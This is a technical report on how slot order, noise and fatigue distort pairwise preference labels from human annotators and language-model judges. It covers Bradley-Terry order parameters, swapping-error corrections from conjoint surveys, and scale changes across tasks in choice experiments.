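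In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared 30 chatbots in ten Indian languages. Each chatbot supplied the first and second answers equally often, so stronger chatbots were not concentrated in one position. Annotators worked on smartphones and could choose A, B or a tie. Watts and colleagues repeated 10% of the comparisons with the answers swapped, and the verdict stayed the same in over 90% of cases on average. They conclude that position bias was very low.

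If the sample contained many close pairs, the result rules out a large position effect on them. It does not rule out a moderate effect in general. Three annotators judged each comparison, and the majority decided. Suppose all three have a position effect of 1 and the pair is lopsided, with s × d = 3. Each annotator alone would give the same answer in both orders 87% of the time. The majority would do so 96% of the time, assuming the annotators answer independently and nobody chooses a tie. The 90% figure therefore depends on how far apart the chatbots were. Some of the 30 chatbots were much weaker than others, so many of the comparisons were probably easy.

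More recent measurements on people come mainly from tasks with more than two options. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered multiple-choice questions with four options. When the order was random, they chose the first option in 20.9% of 1,618 answers, compared with the 25% expected by chance. On a set of difficult science questions where the correct answer was always listed first, they chose the first option 38.2% of the time. The paper treats this as a sign of position bias, but the figure is also the participants' score on those questions.

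*The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025) showed reviewers a page of images in random order and asked them to pick the ones that most resembled a reference image. They too often picked images in the slots nearest to the reference. This had little effect on the results, because reviewers made most of their errors between images that were almost equally similar. People avoided the first option in one study and favoured the nearest slots in the other, which suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the task and the layout.

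### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of annotators, and it is easy to show these AI judges every pair in both orders. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve such judges on 2,205 pairs in seven languages, using five criteria such as truthfulness and overall quality. On average, judges chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of decisions and the second slot in both orders in 4.2%. They gave the same verdict on the responses in both orders in 64.8%. Most of the remaining decisions were a tie in one order and a win in the other.

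| Judge | First-slot lock | Second-slot lock | Verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |

A judge that flips a coin would lock onto each slot 25% of the time, so a lock alone doesn't prove a position effect. The difference between the two lock rates is better evidence. Qwen2.5-7B clearly favours the first slot, and GPT-5 mildly favours the second.

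These numbers don't show that people are less biased than AI judges. In *PARIKSHA*, the AI judge GPT-4 also gave the same verdict over 90% of the time, so the choice of pairs may matter as much as the choice of judge. In *PRIMEAPE*, human annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of the cases without a tie, on every criterion except safety. That could be a position effect, or better chatbots may have supplied answer A more often.

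An AI judge's position effect may also be unstable. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which language models chose between a text by a person and one by a model. Across runs, they chose the first text between 10.9% and 92.3% of the time. In the median run, order determined the choice on 40% of the items. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one and 49% in the other. A correction estimated from one run could therefore be badly wrong for another.

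### Adding the slot to the Bradley-Terry model

Davidson and Beaver (1977) extended the Bradley-Terry model with a parameter for order within the pair. The model gives each answer a positive strength π, which is e raised to the power of s times its utility. In one form of the extension, the answer in the first slot has its strength multiplied by γ:

P(A over B) when A comes first = γ × π_A / (γ × π_A + π_B)

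P(A over B) when A comes second = π_A / (π_A + γ × π_B)

If γ is e^g, the log odds of A are x + g when A is first and x − g when it is second, as in the logit model with a constant pull. A value of γ above 1 favours the first slot.

The simplest way to identify g is to collect picks on one pair in both orders. Half the sum of the two log odds is x, and half their difference is g. In the earlier example, the log odds were 2.5 and 0.5, so x = 1.5 and g = 1. Two shares are just enough to determine two unknowns, so one pair can't test whether the pull is constant. With several pairs in both orders, the analyst can estimate g for each pair and check whether the estimates differ by more than chance. The memory account, unlike a constant g, predicts that the estimates fall as the average quality of the pair rises.

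An analyst can sometimes estimate g even if no pair ever appears in both orders. Suppose A is shown before B in one pair, B before C in another, and A before C in a third. The log odds for each pair are its utility difference multiplied by s, plus g. The utility difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, so adding the first two log odds and subtracting the third leaves g. This works only if the differences add up as they do in the Bradley-Terry model. Anything else that disturbs the sum, such as an ignored effect that shrinks small gaps more than large ones, will distort the estimate of g.

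The method fails if a new chatbot is always shown first against a set of old ones, because raising its utility by 1 (with s at 1) and lowering g by 1 leaves every choice probability unchanged.

In chatbot projects, each question often has only one pair of answers, shown in only one order. A reward model can still estimate g, because it scores all the texts with the same function. If the software randomised the slots and recorded them, the developer only needs to add one constant to the predicted log odds of the first answer. This isn't possible with a dataset that stores a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer without their slots.

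### Why an even split can hide a position effect

Watts and colleagues also report that annotators chose A and B about equally often. With responses balanced across the two positions, this is good evidence against a position bias that all annotators share. However, some annotators could still favor A and others B, because opposite biases cancel in the total.

If two annotators both have s × d = 1.5, but one has a position effect of g = +1 and the other has g = −1, the first slot gets half their combined picks when the order is random. Each annotator's estimated log odds are still 1.23 instead of 1.5, because the attenuation depends on the size of g, not its sign.

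A single annotator can produce the same cancellation. The table below uses the weights from the memory example, 0.6 for the first slot and 1 for the second, with no constant bias. In both pairs A's utility is 1 higher than B's, but one pair is well above what the annotator expects and the other is well below.

| Pair | A's share when it comes first | A's share when it comes second | First slot's overall share |
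|---|---|---|---|
| Two good answers (a = 2.5, b = 1.5) | 50.0% | 83.2% | 33.4% |
| Two poor answers (a = −1.5, b = −2.5) | 83.2% | 50.0% | 66.6% |

If half the pairs are good and half are poor, the first slot gets exactly 50% of the picks. An analyst who estimated a single g for all pairs would get zero, even though swapping the order changes A's share by 33 percentage points in every pair.

The position biases of real AI judges can also cancel in this way. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that score one text by choosing from a list of five grades. They rotated and reversed the list so that each grade appeared equally often in each position. On a set of stories, GPT-OSS-20B chose the grade in the first position 26.4% of the time and Gemma-3-27B did so 13.9% of the time. Their average is 20.2%, almost exactly the 20% expected without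 bias.

DeepSeek-V3's nearly equal lock rates in *PRIMEAPE* are harder to interpret. The model may favour the first slot on some pairs and the second on others, or it may answer some pairs at random. Repeating the pairs in the same order would help distinguish these possibilities.

An even split may also be an artefact of how researchers prepared the data. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined human votes from three existing datasets and randomly labelled the answers A and B. The human votes went to B almost exactly 50% of the time. Random labelling guarantees this however strongly the original slots influenced the voters, so a position effect in the human votes could be detected only from the original slots. The AI judges chose after the labelling, so their choices could still show a position effect. They picked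 B 53.1% of the time for GPT-5.1, 61.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52.1% for Gemini 3 Flash.

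## What repeated questions reveal, in the same order and swapped

A position effect can exist even when choices split evenly between the two slots, and showing the same pair twice can expose it. A same-order repeat keeps both answers in their slots, and a swapped repeat exchanges them. An annotator who always clicks left picks the same answer on every same-order repeat and the other answer on every swapped one. An analyst who uses only one kind of repeat can't make this comparison and may count every changed choice as random error.

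### Asking the same question twice

Clayton and colleagues reran eight published conjoint experiments from political science, on subjects such as housing developments, climate agreements and immigration. They recruited 3,289 American respondents and gave each two of the experiments. In each experiment, the respondent chose one profile from each of five pairs, then saw the first pair again with the left and right columns swapped.

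The new estimates closely matched the published ones, with a median correlation of 0.9, but respondents picked the same profile both times in only 77% of cases on average, with a range of 73.0% to 80.7% across experiments. That is about halfway between chance and perfect consistency, even though all the respondents had passed an attention check. In a separate survey with a week between rounds, respondents repeated their choice 79.5% of the time for pairs of candidates and 86.7% to 97.4% of the time for ordinary two-option questions about party and policy.

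Clayton and colleagues attribute the changed answers to swapping error, the probability τ that a respondent reports the opposite of her preference. If the errors are independent, her two answers agree when both are right, with probability (1 − τ)², or when both are wrong, with probability τ². So

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

and solving for τ gives

τ = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

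At 75% agreement τ is 0.146, so about 15% of the recorded choices are the opposite of what the respondent prefers.

These errors multiply every share's distance from 50% by 1 − 2τ, which equals √(2 × agreement − 1). The correction divides the observed distance by that factor.

| Agreement | τ | 1 − 2τ | Estimated effects are multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.0% | 0.161 | 0.678 | 1.47 |
| 75.0% | 0.146 | 0.707 | 1.41 |
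| 80.7% | 0.108 | 0.784 | 1.28 |

At 75% agreement, correcting for random noise raises a recorded majority of 60% to 64%. It also raises an attribute's estimated effect on the share from 10 points to 14.

The correction can also change comparisons between groups, because each group gets its own τ. In one of the eight experiments, Republicans had seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who work as house cleaners. After the correction, Democrats were more opposed. Clayton and colleagues made 4,422 such comparisons, and the correction widened about 82% of the differences, narrowed about 12% and reversed about 5%.

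For old datasets with no repeats, they estimate agreement by extrapolation. A respondent's answers to two tasks agree more often when the tasks differ in fewer attributes. They fit a straight line to this relationship and extend it to zero differences. In all eight experiments, the estimate was close to the agreement measured with real repeats.

### A definite preference or a leaning

In the logit model, the annotator picks A with a probability that depends on how strongly she prefers it, rather than having a fixed answer that she sometimes gets wrong. With s × d = 1.5 and no position effect, she picks A 81.8% of the time, and two independent judgments of the same pair agree 70.2% of the time. From that agreement rate, the formula gives τ = 0.182, and the correction raises 81.8% to 100%. This is the right result for an analyst who wants to know which response she prefers, but it discards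 the strength of the preference, which a reward model needs.

In their supplement, Clayton and colleagues accept that analysts should not use the correction if choices follow a random utility model, such as the logit, with no additional swapping error. They reject that model for conjoint surveys, partly because people violate expected utility theory. This is a weak reason, because expected utility theory is about how people value gambles, and someone can violate it while still choosing more consistently when two options are far apart in value.

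Their better evidence comes from 48 pairs of news articles shown to two separate samples. If lopsided pairs produced fewer errors, the pairs with high agreement in one sample should also have had high agreement in the other. The correlation was only 0.23, which chance could explain. Differences between kinds of respondents were far more stable, with a correlation of 0.85. Younger respondents and men were less consistent.

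But the figure for each pair is an average over many readers, who differ in which choices they find hard. A choice between celebrity gossip and health news may be easy for one reader and hard for another. The average can be the same for every pair even if each reader makes most of her errors on the choices that are close for her. In the lottery experiments of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, closeness did predict inconsistency. A single τ may therefore describe a survey population fairly well but be wrong for one annotator's easy and hard pairs.

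On their project page, Clayton and colleagues call much of the variation in conjoint answers "effectively random noise". They base this partly on a regression in the supplement that predicts whether a respondent repeats her choice. The content of the pair explained 0.3% of the variation and the respondent's characteristics 8.4%. They attribute the remaining 91.3% to random swapping error. But that remainder includes the effects of everything left out of the regression, including which side of the screen each option appeared on. Even a perfect model would leave much of the variation unexplained, because the outcome is yes or no and the model can predict only its probability.

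### Where the position effect goes

Clayton and colleagues write in a footnote that any effects of profile order will be "subsumed" under swapping error. In the supplement, they test for these effects in the eight replications and report p-values between 0.001 and 0.275. Six of the eight are 0.05 or lower, whereas fewer than one would be expected by chance. So order did affect choices in most of these experiments, though the p-values don't measure how much.

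In three other surveys, Clayton and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to see the repeated pair in the same order or swapped. The two agreement rates differed by two to three percentage points in each survey: 89.0% and 86.5% in the first, 86.1% and 83.3% in the second, and 85.8% and 83.5% in the third. According to the supplement, agreement was slightly higher when the order stayed the same, which would make the higher rate in each survey the same-order one. A footnote in the main article instead has the same-order rate slightly lower in two of the three surveys. The two accounts conflict even if the supplement is describing the average, because the gaps are so similar in size that reversing two of them would reverse the average too. The rates themselves are also uncertain. Elsewhere in the supplement, overall agreement within a session is 88% for the first survey, which fits the rates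 above, but 61% and 62% for the other two.

The supplement's direction is the one that a position effect predicts, and some algebra shows how large the effect would have to be. Let p1 be the probability that an annotator picks A when it comes first, and p2 the probability when it comes second. Suppose that her answers are independent apart from this, and that half of the same-order repeats show A first both times. Then

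same-order agreement = ½ [p1² + (1 − p1)²] + ½ [p2² + (1 − p2)²]

swapped agreement = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves

gap = (p1 − p2)²

Over many annotators and pairs, the gap is the average of these squares, so it can be negative only by chance. For the annotator with s × d = 1.5 and g = 1, the two probabilities are 92.4% and 62.2%. Her same-order agreement is 69.5% and her swapped agreement is 60.4%. The gap of 9.1 points is the square of 0.302, the difference between the two probabilities.

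A gap of 2.5 percentage points between the two kinds of repeats, or 0.025, has a square root of 0.158, so swapping the columns would typically shift the probability of a choice by about 16 points. Because the gap reflects the square of the shift, even a moderate shift produces a small gap. A small gap is therefore poor evidence that order hardly matters.

The gap would also be 2.5 points if one respondent in forty always clicked the same side and order had no effect on anyone else. The 16 points are a root mean square across respondents, so no individual respondent need have an order effect of that size.

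Memory could also widen the gap. A respondent who remembers clicking left last time and clicks left again will agree with herself on a same-order repeat and disagree on a swapped one. Clayton and colleagues swapped the columns partly to stop people from repeating an answer by reflex. They report that none of their 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing the same pair twice. In one survey they asked 134 people to explain their last choice and say whether anything had given them second thoughts, and nobody brought up the repetition. But nobody was asked about it directly, so some respondents may have recognised the repeat without mentioning it.

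### What "subsumed" does to the correction

Swapping error can account for the position effect exactly, but only if the repeated questions show the options in random order. In the main data, option A is sometimes first and sometimes second. If every repeat reverses the original order, position causes more disagreement between a respondent's two answers than it would if both orders were random.

For example, the annotator with g = 1 prefers A, so in Clayton and colleagues' terms the true share is 100%. With random order she picks A 77.3% of the time, which is only 0.55 times as far from 50%.

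| Repeats used to estimate τ | Agreement | Implied factor (1 − 2τ) | Share for A after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | 69.5% | 0.62 | 94% |
| Random order | 64.9% | 0.55 | 100% |
| Swapped | 60.4% | 0.46 | 110% |

Swapped repeats overcorrect so much here that the corrected share is impossible. In general, when all annotators are alike and the true factor is f, the squared factor implied by random repeats is f². It is f² plus the gap for same-order repeats and f² minus the gap for swapped repeats.

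In the eight replications, the error in the correction is probably small. If respondents were alike, an average swapped agreement of 77% and a gap of 2.5 points would put the correct multiplier at 1.33. The swapped repeats give 1.36, so corrected effects would be about 2% too large. Clayton and colleagues are therefore right that swapping the columns barely changes their correction, but this doesn't show that position has little effect on people's choices.

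### When one annotator in five always clicks left

Differences between annotators cause a separate problem. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A, and the two responses are shown in random order. 20% of annotators always click left, whatever they prefer, and the other 80% always choose the response they prefer. The left-clickers split evenly between A and B, so the recorded share for A is 66%. Its distance from 50% has fallen from 20 points to 16, so the true factor by which it shrinks is 0.80.

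| Repeats used to estimate τ | Agreement | Implied factor | Share for A after correction (true value 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | 100% | 1.00 | 66.0% |
| Random order | 90% | 0.89 | 67.9% |
| Swapped | 80% | 0.77 | 70.7% |

Same-order repeats suggest that the data are perfect and need no correction. Random-order repeats, which gave the exact answer when all annotators were alike, now lead to a correction that is too small. The formula takes the square root of the average squared factor, which is larger than the average factor when annotators differ in consistency. Here the factor is 1 for careful annotators and 0 for left-clickers, so the average is 0.80, but the root of the average square is 0.89.

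Swapped repeats come closest to the true factor because two errors partly offset each other. Differences in consistency make the implied factor too large, and the position effect makes it too small. These errors nearly cancel when there are few left-clickers. If left-clickers are 10% of annotators, swapped repeats imply a factor of 0.894, and the true factor is 0.900. At 40%, the implied factor is 0.45 and the true factor is 0.60, so the corrected share is 77% instead of 70%.

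If the careless fifth of annotators flip coins instead of clicking left, the recorded share is again 66% and the true factor again 0.80, but agreement is 90% on every kind of repeat, and every design corrects the share to 67.9%. An analyst with only randomly ordered repeats can't distinguish coin-flippers from left-clickers, because agreement is 90% in both cases. Separate figures for same-order and swapped repeats would distinguish them, because agreement is 90% on both kinds with coin-flippers, but 100% on same-order repeats and 80% on swapped ones with left-clickers. A project could filter out either group, but a better screen layout might also help with left-clickers and wouldn't with coin-flippers.

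### Answers that depend on one another

All of these calculations assume that an annotator's two answers are independent once her preference and the order are fixed, which Clayton and colleagues state is the key assumption of their method. They report no evidence that earlier tasks carry over into later ones. Their footnote gives 0.18 as the *largest* p-value across the eight studies, but they presumably meant the smallest, since otherwise all eight would be low.

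The psychologist Michael Birnbaum developed true-and-error models, which make the weaker assumption that a person has a true preference during a session and makes independent errors around it. That preference may change between sessions. Birnbaum argued from repeated choices between gambles that people's answers do not behave like independent draws from one fixed probability.

Suppose an annotator prefers A on half of all days and B on the rest, and never makes an error. Over many days she picks A 50% of the time. Her answers on the same day always agree, whereas independent draws would agree only half the time. Repeating a question within a session therefore shows no inconsistency, while repeating it on another day makes her answers look random.

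With errors, let a be agreement within a session and D the probability that the true preference has changed by the next one. Then

agreement between sessions = a − D × (2a − 1)

Data in Clayton and colleagues' supplement allow an estimate of D. Volunteers in a survey about housing developments judged the same pairs twice in one session and again two weeks later. They agreed with their own earlier answers 88% of the time within the session and 79% between sessions, which gives a D of about 12%. This estimate is rough because the 88% comes from 885 people and the 79% from the 361 who came back, who may be unusually consistent.

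In this model, a "true preference" includes anything that lasts for a whole session and affects both answers in the same way, such as a bad mood or tiredness, so it can change without the person changing their mind about housing. Much of what this report calls a within-annotator effect would therefore count as preference. In the supplement, Clayton and colleagues argue that the answers people happen to give on a Wednesday morning are not all that matters, since Thursday's could be quite different. But their preferred design repeats the question after only a few minutes, so an influence that lasts all Wednesday morning will not show up as disagreement.

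### Retests of judgments about chatbot answers

Retests in AI labelling are much smaller. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to a question of their own, one of which drew on stored information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). If the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 57% to 79%.

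The 68% should not go into the formula for τ. Participants could also rate the answers "about the same", so a failure to repeat a preference was not necessarily a reversal. The retest is also too small to detect a position effect like the one in the conjoint surveys, since detecting a gap of 2.5 points between same-order and swapped repeats would take thousands of comparisons.

Participants repeated 73.9% of their 46 "much better" judgments and 58.6% of their 29 "slightly better" ones. A single swapping error rate would predict no difference, while the logit model predicts a higher rate for "much better" judgments. With so few comparisons, though, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Because of this pattern, the researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs. This gives cleaner labels but removes the close pairs, where a position effect has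 the most influence.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had annotators rate the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale, then repeated pairs after a delay with the order reversed. Annotators gave the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point. This looks more consistent than the choices in the conjoint surveys, but the tasks are hard to compare. A similarity rating applies to the pair as a whole, so an annotator who favours the left-hand answer cannot express that preference.

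### Other tests of consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing annotators for four kinds of consistency and argue that a genuine preference should usually show all of them. Temporal consistency means giving the same answer at another time, framing consistency means giving it when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and order consistency means giving it when the options swap places. Cross-item consistency means taking the same position on different items that involve the same value.

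Their experiments focus on time and wording, and use ratings rather than choices between pairs. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, one annotator saw the same exchange three times, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 16.7% of ratings on equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points.

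Ghafouri and colleagues classify the greeting as a non-attitude, an answer with no preference behind it. That is plausible, but three ratings can't establish it. The annotator may have compared the greeting with whatever she had just read, and checking this would require a record of the preceding items. They list randomised presentation as the requirement for order consistency. Randomisation is enough to estimate an average position effect if the positions are recorded, but finding out whether a particular annotator changes her answer requires showing her the same pair again in the opposite order.

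Some of the disagreement in a retest may come from the extra work it requires. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, cites Klaus Krippendorff's warning that retesting can make annotators more careless and distracted, and that tired annotators relax their standards. Amidei instead proposes checking whether choices are transitive, meaning that an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The analyst can test this without showing any pair twice.

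The transitivity check works poorly when annotators must pick a winner. Three forced choices can come out in eight ways, six of them transitive, so an annotator who chooses at random passes 75% of the time. Amidei therefore considers the measure unsuitable unless annotators may declare a tie. The check also misses an annotator who always picks the option on the left. If the software always puts A to the left of B and C, and B to the left of C, this annotator prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, which is transitive.

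## Fatigue and learning over a session

Krippendorff's warning about tired annotators applies to any long session, whether or not pairs are repeated. An annotator who judges two hundred pairs may get bored and read less carefully, or she may work out what she is looking for and choose more consistently. In either case, an analyst who pools her early and late answers fits one set of parameters to behaviour that changed during the session.

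### Scale, tastes and threshold

Let t be a pair's place in the session. With a subscript t on everything that can change, the logit choice model becomes

log odds of A = s_t × (w_t · x) + g_t × z

where x lists the differences between A and B on attributes such as accuracy and brevity, w_t holds the weight of each attribute, and z again gives A's slot (+1 for first, −1 for second).

If the scale s_t falls, the shares for all pairs move toward 50%. If the tastes w_t change, the shares change mostly for pairs that trade one attribute against another, such as an accurate answer against a brief one. If g_t changes, choices drift toward one slot. The equivalent in rating tasks is a change in the annotator's threshold for calling a text harmful.

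The table gives a made-up example of each change. In every row, A's log odds average 1.5 over the session. For the change in tastes, A is more accurate and B is briefer. Accuracy has a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 1 early on, and both have a weight of 2 later. For the change in threshold, the annotator leans toward the first slot early (g = 1) and toward the second slot late (g = −1), and the software randomises the order.

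| What changes | Log odds of A, early | Log odds of A, late | A's pooled share | Estimated log odds | Agreement between an early and a late answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 81.8% | 1.50 | 70.2% |
| Scale halves | 2 | 1 | 80.6% | 1.42 | 67.6% |
| Tastes shift | 3 | 0 | 72.6% | 0.98 | 50.0% |
| Threshold shifts | 2.5 or 0.5 | 0.5 or 2.5 | 77.3% | 1.23 | 64.9% |

Every change lowers the estimate and the agreement, just as random noise would. The halved scale does the least damage, because the pooled estimate stays close to the average of the early and late values. The shift in tastes does the most damage, and an analyst could easily mistake it for carelessness.

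The shift in threshold also distorts the comparison between same-order and swapped repeats. A stable position effect makes same-order repeats agree more often than swapped ones. In this example, an early and a late judgment agree 60.4% of the time in the same order and 69.5% when the answers are swapped, because the annotator's lean has also switched sides and so favors the same answer both times.

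These figures assume that each annotator gets the pairs in her own random order. If everyone gets the same order, the change affects the same pairs for every annotator. When the scale halves, a pair that always comes late will seem to have half its true utility difference, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that its two items are close in utility.

### The task-specific scale model

Researchers who run choice surveys usually look for fatigue in the scale. Their model is

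U = s_t × V + error

where U is an option's utility to the respondent in task t and V is the part that the analyst predicts from the option's attributes. The weights inside V are the same in every task, and so is the spread of the errors. As in the earlier comparison of groups, the analyst fixes one scale (here s_1 = 1) and has to assume that tastes stay the same. A falling s_t suggests fatigue or boredom, and a rising one suggests learning.

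A likelihood-ratio test shows whether the extra scales are worth having. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the choices people actually made. It can only rise when the model gains parameters, so the question is whether it rises by more than chance would produce. The test statistic is

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with a scale for each task − log-likelihood with one scale)

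If the scale never changes, LR roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, where T is the number of tasks.

Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, applied the test to 304 Australian commuters who each made 16 choices between routes. The log-likelihood rose from −2,668.39 to −2,644.62, so LR is 47.5, far above the 5% threshold of 25.0 for 15 degrees of freedom. The scale therefore changed during the survey, rising from 1 in the first task to 1.31 in the last. A significant result doesn't show whether the scale rose or fell, so the analyst has to check the estimates.

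### A falling scale among Dutch travellers

Most of the worry about fatigue goes back to one dataset from the Netherlands. In *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, Bradley and Daly (1992) analysed 2,929 choices by 234 people between train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of transfers and comfort. The 1994 journal version, *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, became the standard reference.

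The first pair was a warm-up in which one service was obviously better. Software then drew pairs at random from nine services until it could infer the person's full ranking, which took about 13 choices on average and rarely more than 16. Relative to the second choice, the scale was 0.96 at the fourth, 0.63 at the tenth and 0.24 from the fifteenth onward. At those values, an option that people would pick 88% of the time at the second choice would be picked only 62% of the time by the end. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 112, above the 5% threshold of 23.7.

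Bradley and Daly checked that their method did not cause the decline. They replaced the real answers with simulated ones that had constant error variance, and the decline disappeared. They recommended no more than about ten comparisons per experiment.

Another possible explanation, which the simulation does not rule out, is the way the software chose its questions. Once a person has preferred A to B and B to C, the software can infer that she prefers A to C, so it doesn't need to ask. It can't infer the order of two services that are neighbours in her ranking, so later questions are increasingly about neighbours. The scale model allows for close pairs, but it measures closeness with the average weights of all 234 people. Someone with unusual tastes may rank two services side by side that are far apart by those weights, and the late questions would pick out such pairs. Her answers would then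 seem noisier as the survey went on, even if she never tired. The simulation could not reproduce this effect because it kept the pairs that real respondents had seen and changed only the answers.

Hess, Daly and colleagues suspect a different feature of the same design, which repeated the nine services in new pairs and may have bored people more than fresh options would have.

Bradley and Daly also concluded that the scale had changed but not the tastes. Separate weights for each place in the sequence improved the log-likelihood by 33 units for 45 extra parameters, and they call this improvement insignificant. But the test statistic is twice the improvement, or 66, which is above the 5% threshold of 61.7. Tastes may therefore have changed in these data as well.

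### Nine samples without a general decline

Hess and colleagues fitted task-specific scales to nine samples from five transport surveys. Drivers in Atlanta chose between free lanes, toll lanes and carpooling. British respondents traded rail travel time, cost and safety against one another, Danes traded travel time against cost, and drivers in Sydney and another Australian city chose between routes. Each respondent got the tasks in random order, so a hard question was no more likely to come late than early. In the British survey, the tasks were shuffled within each of three blocks, and the order of the blocks also varied.

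The table shows the scale in the last task, with the scale in the first task set to 1. A mixed logit lets the attribute weights vary from person to person, so differences in taste do not inflate the error.

| Sample | Respondents | Tasks | Last scale, simple logit | Last scale, mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta 1 | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Atlanta 2 | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Atlanta 3 | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
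| British | 397 | 15 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| Danish commuters | 472 | 8 | 1.21 | 2.91 |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | 8 | 0.61 | 1.97 |
| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 | 1.78 |
| Sydney non-commuters | 205 | 16 | 1.09 | 1.68 |
| Second Australian city | 304 | 16 | 1.31 | 1.71 |

With the simple logit, the scale varied significantly in six of the nine samples, but only the Danish non-commuters ended below their starting point. With the mixed logit, two samples ended slightly below 1, but not significantly. These results are good evidence against a general decline in scale over 8 to 16 tasks.

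It is weaker evidence about longer sessions. If people find the first task hardest, that task sets a low baseline, and the scale can rise and then fall without dropping below 1. In the second Australian city, the scale peaked at 1.65 in the twelfth task and ended at 1.31. Hess and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which learning gave way to fatigue, after six tasks in one and nine in another, and others that found no change. These surveys had far fewer tasks than the two hundred pairs an annotator might judge in one sitting.

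More recent work on short surveys found similar results. In *Learning and Fatigue in Real Discrete Choice Experiments*, Jiang, Penn and Hu (2025) used three sets of repeated choices between two options, each with a real and a hypothetical version. They found no significant learning or fatigue in either version.

### A position effect that wore off

The Danish non-commuters show how a change in one part of the model can be mistaken for a change in another. Their estimated scale dropped from 1 in the first task to 0.35 in the second, which looks like sudden exhaustion. Hess and colleagues traced the drop to the constant for the left-hand option, which corresponds to the position effect g. This constant was so large in the first task that travel time had no significant influence on the choice, but it then shrank rapidly. Because the task-specific scale model multiplies the constant and the attribute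 weights by the same s_t, the shrinking constant lowered the estimated scale.

Hess and colleagues suggest that people simplify an unfamiliar first task by taking the first option. The left-hand constant also declined among the Danish commuters, and constants for particular options tended to decline in some of the other samples, though less clearly. A labelling project that estimates a single g for the whole session may therefore underestimate the position effect on an annotator's first few pairs and overestimate it afterwards. Starting with practice pairs that the analyst discards would remove some of this error.

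### Changing weights

To test whether tastes changed, Hess and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights for every task and compared the result with the model in which only the scale changes. They report a significant improvement in eight of the nine samples, but their tests for the longer surveys contain a mistake. By their own formula, the comparison for Sydney commuters, with 16 tasks and 7 coefficients, has 90 degrees of freedom. Their table uses 34, apparently because they counted the extra coefficients for only eight tasks. The tests for the British sample and the other two Australian samples contain the same mistake.

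With the correct degrees of freedom, the improvement is still significant at the 5% level in the British sample (p ≈ 0.01) but not in the three Australian ones (p ≈ 0.72 for Sydney commuters, 0.06 for Sydney non-commuters and 0.36 for the second city). That leaves five of the nine samples in which weights changed by more than the scale can explain.

Most of the variation had no clear direction. Among the exceptions, British respondents gave more weight to cost, time and safety as the survey went on, though the increases differed in size, and the third Atlanta sample became more sensitive to tolls and travel time. Hess and colleagues think these respondents may have been discovering their preferences. If so, an analyst who discards their late answers for fear of fatigue is discarding the more trustworthy ones.

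Adding task-specific scales hardly changed the estimated trade-offs between attributes. The largest change relative to its uncertainty was among Danish commuters, whose estimated value of an hour's travel time went from 55.5 to 53.4 kroner, a difference chance could easily explain. This makes sense because a change in scale doesn't affect the ratios of the weights, and random task order keeps the change from being tied to particular options. Bradley and Daly found the same in their data, where the value of an hour stayed between 11.2 and 11.6 guilders.

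A reward model has less protection, because chatbot training also uses the size of the reward differences, which a lower average scale shrinks.

### Whether only some people change

An average can hide a minority who tire quickly. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, looked for such people among 624 respondents in Ireland and Northern Ireland. Each respondent made 16 choices. The options were two plans to save rare fish species in a lake, both of which cost money, and doing nothing, which was free but would let all five species die out.

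Campbell and colleagues divided the tasks into early (the first eight), middle (the next four) and late (the last four) phases because this split generally fitted best. When they assumed that everyone changed in the same way, the scale was about 12% lower in the late phase than in the middle phase, which looks like mild fatigue.

Campbell and colleagues then used the model to sort respondents into classes, each with its own pattern of change. In the best-fitting version, about 66% of respondents kept the same tastes and scale throughout, about 17% changed their tastes, and about 17% changed their scale. Most of those who changed did so both early and late, which they interpreted as learning followed by fatigue.

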